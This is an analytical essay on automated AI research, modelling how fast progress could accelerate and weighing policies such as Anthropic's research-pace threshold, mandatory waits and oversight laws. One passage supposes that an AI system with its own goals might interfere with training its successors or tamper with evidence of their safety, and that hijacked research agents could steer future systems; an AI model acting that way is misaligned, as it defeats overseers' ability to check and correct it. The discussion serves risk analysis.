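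A short delay cannot make a weak loop self-sustaining. In the example with three loops, the research loop by itself is below the threshold, however short its delay. To get self-sustaining acceleration, the company would have to wait for revenue to turn into new chips, and the slowest necessary loop would then largely set the pace.

The claim about equipment is also the most doubtful of the three, because the software loop needs few new chips only if research doesn't require many more large experiments. In that case, AI research ability could bring years of progress before revenue from other abilities had paid for a first new data centre. Otherwise, even an AI that is very good at research will need money earned by AI that is good at office work.

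## Whether the danger depends on an explosion

Premise 6 is that the danger comes from the acceleration of AI research, not only from the level of ability that AI systems reach. In the growth model, a large increase in research effort can speed up progress for years even when r is below 1 and the acceleration can't sustain itself. Evidence that r is below 1 is therefore less reassuring than it would be if only a self-sustaining acceleration were dangerous.

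### A burst without an explosion

Suppose algorithmic efficiency is growing threefold a year, roughly its recent rate, when automation suddenly raises research effort tenfold. From then on, effort grows in proportion to efficiency, as in the simple growth model. If λ is 0.6, the jump in effort makes progress about four times as fast. With A starting at 1:

growth rate of A = ln 3 × 10^0.6 × A^(λ−β)

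Growth slows as A rises if r = 0.8 (β = 0.75) and speeds up if r = 1.2 (β = 0.5). The table compares both cases with that of a company that never gets the jump and keeps improving its algorithms threefold a year.

| Time since the jump | No jump | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 2.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 6.6-fold | 12-fold |
| 1 year | 3-fold | 29-fold | 310-fold |
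| 2 years | 9-fold | 270-fold | about a billionfold |

At r = 1.2, the model diverges after about 2.3 years. At r = 0.8, progress starts slowing right after the jump but takes about 4.5 years to fall back to threefold a year. By then, efficiency has risen 10,000-fold, which takes the company without the jump 8.4 years.

The size of the burst depends on how far r is below 1. Before the pace returns to normal, efficiency is multiplied by the jump in effort raised to the power r ÷ (1 − r). For a tenfold jump, that is a 10,000-fold gain at r = 0.8 but only a tenfold gain at r = 0.5. At 0.32, the value Erdil and Besiroglu use for the whole economy, the gain is only threefold. Steep enough diminishing returns would therefore prevent a large burst as well as an explosion, but most central estimates for AI software are 0.8 or higher.

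The example leaves out bottlenecks. If a shortage of compute for experiments kept research effort from rising after the jump, the first year would bring a 7-fold gain with r = 0.8 and a 10-fold gain with r = 1.2. Progress would return to its old pace after 11 months in the first case and 16 months in the second. The example also sets no upper limit on how efficient software can become, which matters most for the very large numbers at r = 1.2. And it assumes that automation arrives all at once. AI is taking over research gradually, so some of the extra progress comes earlier and over a longer period, and the easiest improvements have already been made by the time AI takes over the last tasks.

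### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate the size of such a burst, including some of these complications. They simulated what happens once AI can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. In the simulation, the company's stock of chips stayed fixed, and nobody paused the work to understand it or check that it was safe. Their results depend mainly on the assumptions in this table.

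| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Possible gain in efficiency before software reaches its limits | 10^6-fold | 10^11-fold | 10^16-fold |

Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of the initial speed-up partly on a survey of five AI researchers. The researchers' direct estimates correspond to software progress about 10 times as fast, while their answers about each source of the speed-up separately implied 28 times. Davidson and Houlden's own growth equation gives 15 times. They chose a lower median because less capable AI will probably have found many of the easy improvements already.

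Their value for r starts from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They adjust it for much the same reasons as Eth and Davidson, first up to about 4 and then down to 1.7. Finally, they reduce it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse by 2030.

The distance to software's limits involves the most guesswork. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations, whereas a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. They add another four to ten orders of magnitude because the brain could learn more efficiently too. People learn from little data, much of it irrelevant to their work, and the brain's learning methods had to work in a slow biological organ. In the simulations, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit, so an acceleration that begins at r = 1.2 turns into a slowdown after software improves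 by a few orders of magnitude.

Davidson and Houlden put the chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of at least ten years at about 20 per cent. The chances of the same amounts of progress within four months are 40 and 10 per cent. They define a year of progress as the combined gains from software and chips in a year at recent rates. They think software supplied half of those gains, so software alone would need six years' worth of improvements to produce three years of progress. My example with r = 0.8, which has three years of algorithmic progress in the first year, would count as only a year and a half by this measure.

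Davidson and Houlden also put the chance that r is above 1 at about 60 per cent, but that is a separate estimate. Software progress could pass the three-year mark with r somewhat below 1 if it immediately became 32 times as fast, and could miss the mark with r slightly above 1 if its speed only doubled. They don't put much faith in the exact numbers. They are more confident that, averaged over a year, progress could easily be three times as fast as now, but wouldn't be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI. For comparison, it took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT.

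### What extra speed does

Fast progress could be harmful because protective measures take time. Developers have to find out what a new model can do and build safeguards, and software companies have to fix the flaws it can exploit. Sarma and colleagues warn that capabilities could improve faster than institutions can absorb. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* gives a similar reason for watching AI research ability: squeezing many years of progress into months could have enormous effects on national security and society.

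This argument doesn't depend on an explosion. Suppose AI becomes dangerous in some new way after a further 29-fold gain in efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, people have about three years to prepare. In the burst example, they have one year if r is 0.8 and about eight months if r is 1.2. The jump in research effort removes about two years even with r below 1, and raising r to 1.2 removes only about four more months.

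A burst could also widen the gap between companies or countries. If the leading company is one year ahead when its burst begins, and its rival's algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the lead grows to about three years within twelve months, even at r = 0.8. The rival may catch up by stealing the leader's model or copying its methods, so the size of the lead would depend heavily on security. But a three-year lead might change a military balance before anyone had agreed on how to respond.

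The economist Noah Smith thinks people pay too much attention to the possibility of an explosion. In November 2026, he wrote in Noahpinion that slowing AI progress can't prevent one. If AI sets off an explosion once it reaches some level of ability, halving the pace only delays it, perhaps from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and Smith doesn't believe people could achieve that. He also expects alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue its developers' goals, to fall behind as soon as an explosion begins.

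Smith is arguing against an extreme explosion, in which AI becomes godlike almost at once. A few more years of preparation could be much more useful in a burst of the size that Davidson and Houlden expect than in that case. Delay could also affect whether an explosion happens at all. If people kept improving algorithms while a rule kept AI out of the research, AI would eventually take over the work with fewer easy improvements left to find, which would lower r. But companies would also own more chips by then and could run more automated researchers. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

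Smith also argues that ordinary progress may be as dangerous as an explosion. AI's rise in mathematics, which Patel also cites, took about three years, and nobody counts it as an intelligence explosion. Smith expects the present rate of progress to make AI better than people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. He adds that technologies such as electrification spread quickly once they became useful enough for a particular purpose. Even smooth progress in AI could therefore cause a series of sudden changes in the economy.

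This is a good argument against treating an explosion as the only danger. It isn't an argument against slowing down, because people also need time to prepare for dangerous abilities that arrive through ordinary progress. Smith himself says that slowing down might help alignment research keep up if progress is steady. But if ordinary progress is the problem, a government has less reason to single out AI research ability, because it could slow progress just as well by limiting chips or the size of training runs.

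### Dangerous at any speed

Developers have already restricted models because of what they can do, without waiting for evidence of an explosion. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* reports that Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview, introduced in April 2026, to selected organisations for cybersecurity work because of the model's capabilities. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, is also available only to vetted organisations.

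Nobody needed an estimate of r to make these decisions. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which uses productivity reports from the month of the first release, suggests that the feedback loop was too weak to sustain an acceleration. A model that can break into a hospital's computers is equally dangerous whether its developer took one year or five to build it. The hospital has less time to fix its software if the model takes one year, but five years wouldn't help if nobody knew about the flaws.

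Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons without reference to the pace of AI progress. One covers AI that could significantly help people with an ordinary science degree make and use such weapons. The other covers AI that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new one.

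AI research also creates a danger that depends on access rather than speed. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents inside a laboratory can reach its most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who took control of one could subtly influence the development of future systems. Anthropic is also concerned that a system with its own goals might interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence about their safety. Both could happen even if AI research continued at its old pace or slowed down.

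An agent that does AI research can have an opportunity to change how the next model behaves, unlike one that books travel. This is a better reason than speed alone to pay special attention to AI research. But it supports restricting what research agents can access and monitoring what they do, and doesn't necessarily require limiting how good they become at research.

Restrictions on customers don't address the dangers of a developer using its own models. A developer can refuse to sell a model and still use it for its own research, often with fewer safeguards than customers would face. The most capable models may therefore speed up AI research for months before the public can use them.

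### Human control without a ban

In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, supports laws that would prevent companies from letting AI direct the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. He insists that people must be in control in fact as well as in name. He would also require the largest developers to disclose worrying incidents, protect their systems, accept audits and let outside evaluators work inside their teams.

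Ball accepts that AI's help with research could make the best systems significantly more dangerous, including in cryptography, biology and chemistry. He still opposes a ban on that help, because the same abilities have valuable uses. Better chemical design could produce new materials, and advances in synthetic biology could transform medicine. The software flaws that AI finds already exist, and a hostile government may already know about them.

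Ball's best argument is that making AI safe would become much harder, and perhaps impossible, without help from AI. Developers use AI to monitor other AI systems, strengthen their own security and study how models work inside. A ban on all automated AI research would stop this work, and an exemption for safety would be difficult to enforce because, as he notes, research on understanding and aligning models can also make them more capable.

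Ball's two main positions may conflict if progress becomes fast enough. Suppose managers need three months to understand a new system well enough to decide what its successor should be like. They can stay in control if new systems arrive every year, but if systems arrive every month, they have to approve most of them without understanding them, even if they are legally responsible for them. Human control might then require a speed limit in practice, even if AI never formally directed the work. Ball could reply that a law requiring actual control would already impose the necessary delay, but somebody would still have to decide how much understanding is enough.

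### A threshold for the pace of research

Anthropic has tried to define when the pace of progress itself becomes a reason for stronger measures. Its policy sets a threshold for automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, the company tests only AI research, which it says probably suits current systems and is easier to assess. It also argues that faster AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly.

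A company can meet the threshold by building models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It can also meet the threshold through a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The new rate must also be twice the fastest rate sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. This second comparison makes it harder to mistake a recovery from a slow period for the effect of automation.

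The remaining conditions are that automation, rather than more staff or chips, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate of progress squares the factor by which AI improves each year. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency both triple in a normal year, so their product rises ninefold. At twice the rate, it would rise 81-fold. If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year. In my example with r = 0.8, they improve slightly more than that in the first year, so a company could double its rate of progress with r below 1.

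That burst might still fail the last condition, because it starts to slow as soon as the jump ends. A real company would probably be automating more of its research and buying more chips, which could make further acceleration likely at the same r. The threshold therefore measures whether progress is getting faster under actual conditions, whereas self-sustaining acceleration means that progress would keep getting faster even if staff and chips stayed fixed. The actual pace is probably more important to someone who has to prepare for the next model.

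The threshold also covers acceleration before AI can do all the research. METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing that possibility.

### Met by expectation

Anthropic's documents for its stock-market listing show how hard the definition is to apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions. In the original filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

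The day before, Anthropic had said in a newly published safety document for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going. Neither is a claim that AI can improve itself without people. Anthropic also says in the document that Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

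Experts have also disagreed about the date. METR considered a crossing by July plausible, but most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not happened by then. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought after reading METR's later report on Anthropic that it looked as if the company had already crossed the threshold.

Using expectations makes sense because a faster pace shows up in benchmarks only after the research that caused it. In the burst example, current measurements couldn't reliably distinguish r = 0.8 from r = 1.2 after three months. If a government waited for proof that r was above 1, much of the acceleration might be over before it acted. But outsiders can't check a decision based on expectations. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

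Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. The company plans ambitious work on security, complete records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and better attempts to break its own safeguards. It also plans to publish reports on this work, with outside review. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter and include security that can resist the most capable governments and a strong argument that even malicious employees could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

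### A speed limit on feedback

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how people build and govern it, so the choice isn't simply whether to build it. He wants American law to require risk assessments, testing, and independent auditors with access similar to employees'. He also wants it to slow frontier development and limit how quickly AI can improve itself. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help train later ones.

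Such a rule would act directly on the feedback loop. Ord showed that growth can become infinite by a finite date only if rounds of improvement take less and less time. A compulsory 90-day wait would allow at most about four rounds a year in which a new model helps build its successor. The company could still use its older models during the wait, so research would continue. It could also make very large gains in each round, so the rule would slow an acceleration without necessarily preventing a dangerous burst.

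The research time lost to a delay would depend on how much each new model helps. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a gain of one ECI point raises research effort by about 9 per cent. If a new model is one point better than the last, a company that waits 90 days to use it loses about a week of research. If the model is eight points better, it roughly doubles research effort, and the company loses about 45 days. A fixed delay therefore slows research most when feedback is strong, which is also when a delay would be most useful.

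Anthropic is trying a weaker version of this rule. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, with exemptions for safety and security work. It has also postponed the main phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work.

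Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay by a software developer, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original date or the new one. The company also decides for itself when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. These are good reasons to want outside inspection, but they don't show that the delay is false. As the essay says, a company takes a legal risk if it lies to investors.

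Mowshowitz objects from the other side in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example while leading the race encourages other companies to race too. If he is right, waiting two weeks does little to offset the pressure Anthropic creates.

### Precaution when r is uncertain

The chance that r is above 1 may be close to one half. Davidson and Houlden's figure is about 60 per cent. Both of Tadepalli's conditions for an explosion held in 49 per cent of his simulations, although he doesn't treat that as a probability. Whether such odds justify a restriction depends on several other quantities. In the simplest terms, a restriction is worthwhile if:

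chance of harm × size of harm × share of the harm prevented > cost of the restriction

If new evidence cut the chance from 50 to 25 per cent, the benefit would fall by half. People disagree much more about the other quantities. Mowshowitz expects that full recursive self-improvement within the next year or so would probably kill everyone. Smith thinks that slowing down would prevent almost none of the harm from an explosion, while Ball thinks that a ban would have very high costs. Knowing r precisely wouldn't resolve most of their disagreement. The chance of harm also differs from the chance that r is above 1, because a burst could be harmful when r is 0.8 and a bottleneck could prevent one when r is 1.2.

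Some measures take so little effort that they are worthwhile for almost any r. Sarma and colleagues favour policies that would work well across a range of futures. They point out that no company systematically reports how much of its research is automated, how much compute goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Recent transparency laws don't focus on these figures. Reporting them would take little time away from useful research and could narrow the uncertainty about r.

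The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also wants the centre to write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in AI. Both proposals belong to a set of 23 ideas that Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 468*. The others include technology for verifying what AI developers are doing, stronger defences across society, and preparations for international cooperation. These measures would let a government act quickly if the evidence became more worrying, without slowing research now.

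A compulsory wait or a ban needs a stronger justification, because it delays useful work even if no burst is coming. A short wait that a government can lift may still be reasonable if a burst is as likely as not, since people can't undo the effects of an acceleration. But a temporary restriction may be hard to remove, and the harm to patients who needed a delayed medicine can't be undone either. Restricting access to a dangerous model can also reduce its developer's lead. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of its lead of several months by holding Mythos back from February to June.

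A company that slows down alone may mainly hand its lead to a less careful competitor. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz takes the company's October filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow the frontier by itself, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. If so, Anthropic's business depends on the feedback that Amodei wants the law to slow, and a limit would have to apply to its competitors too.
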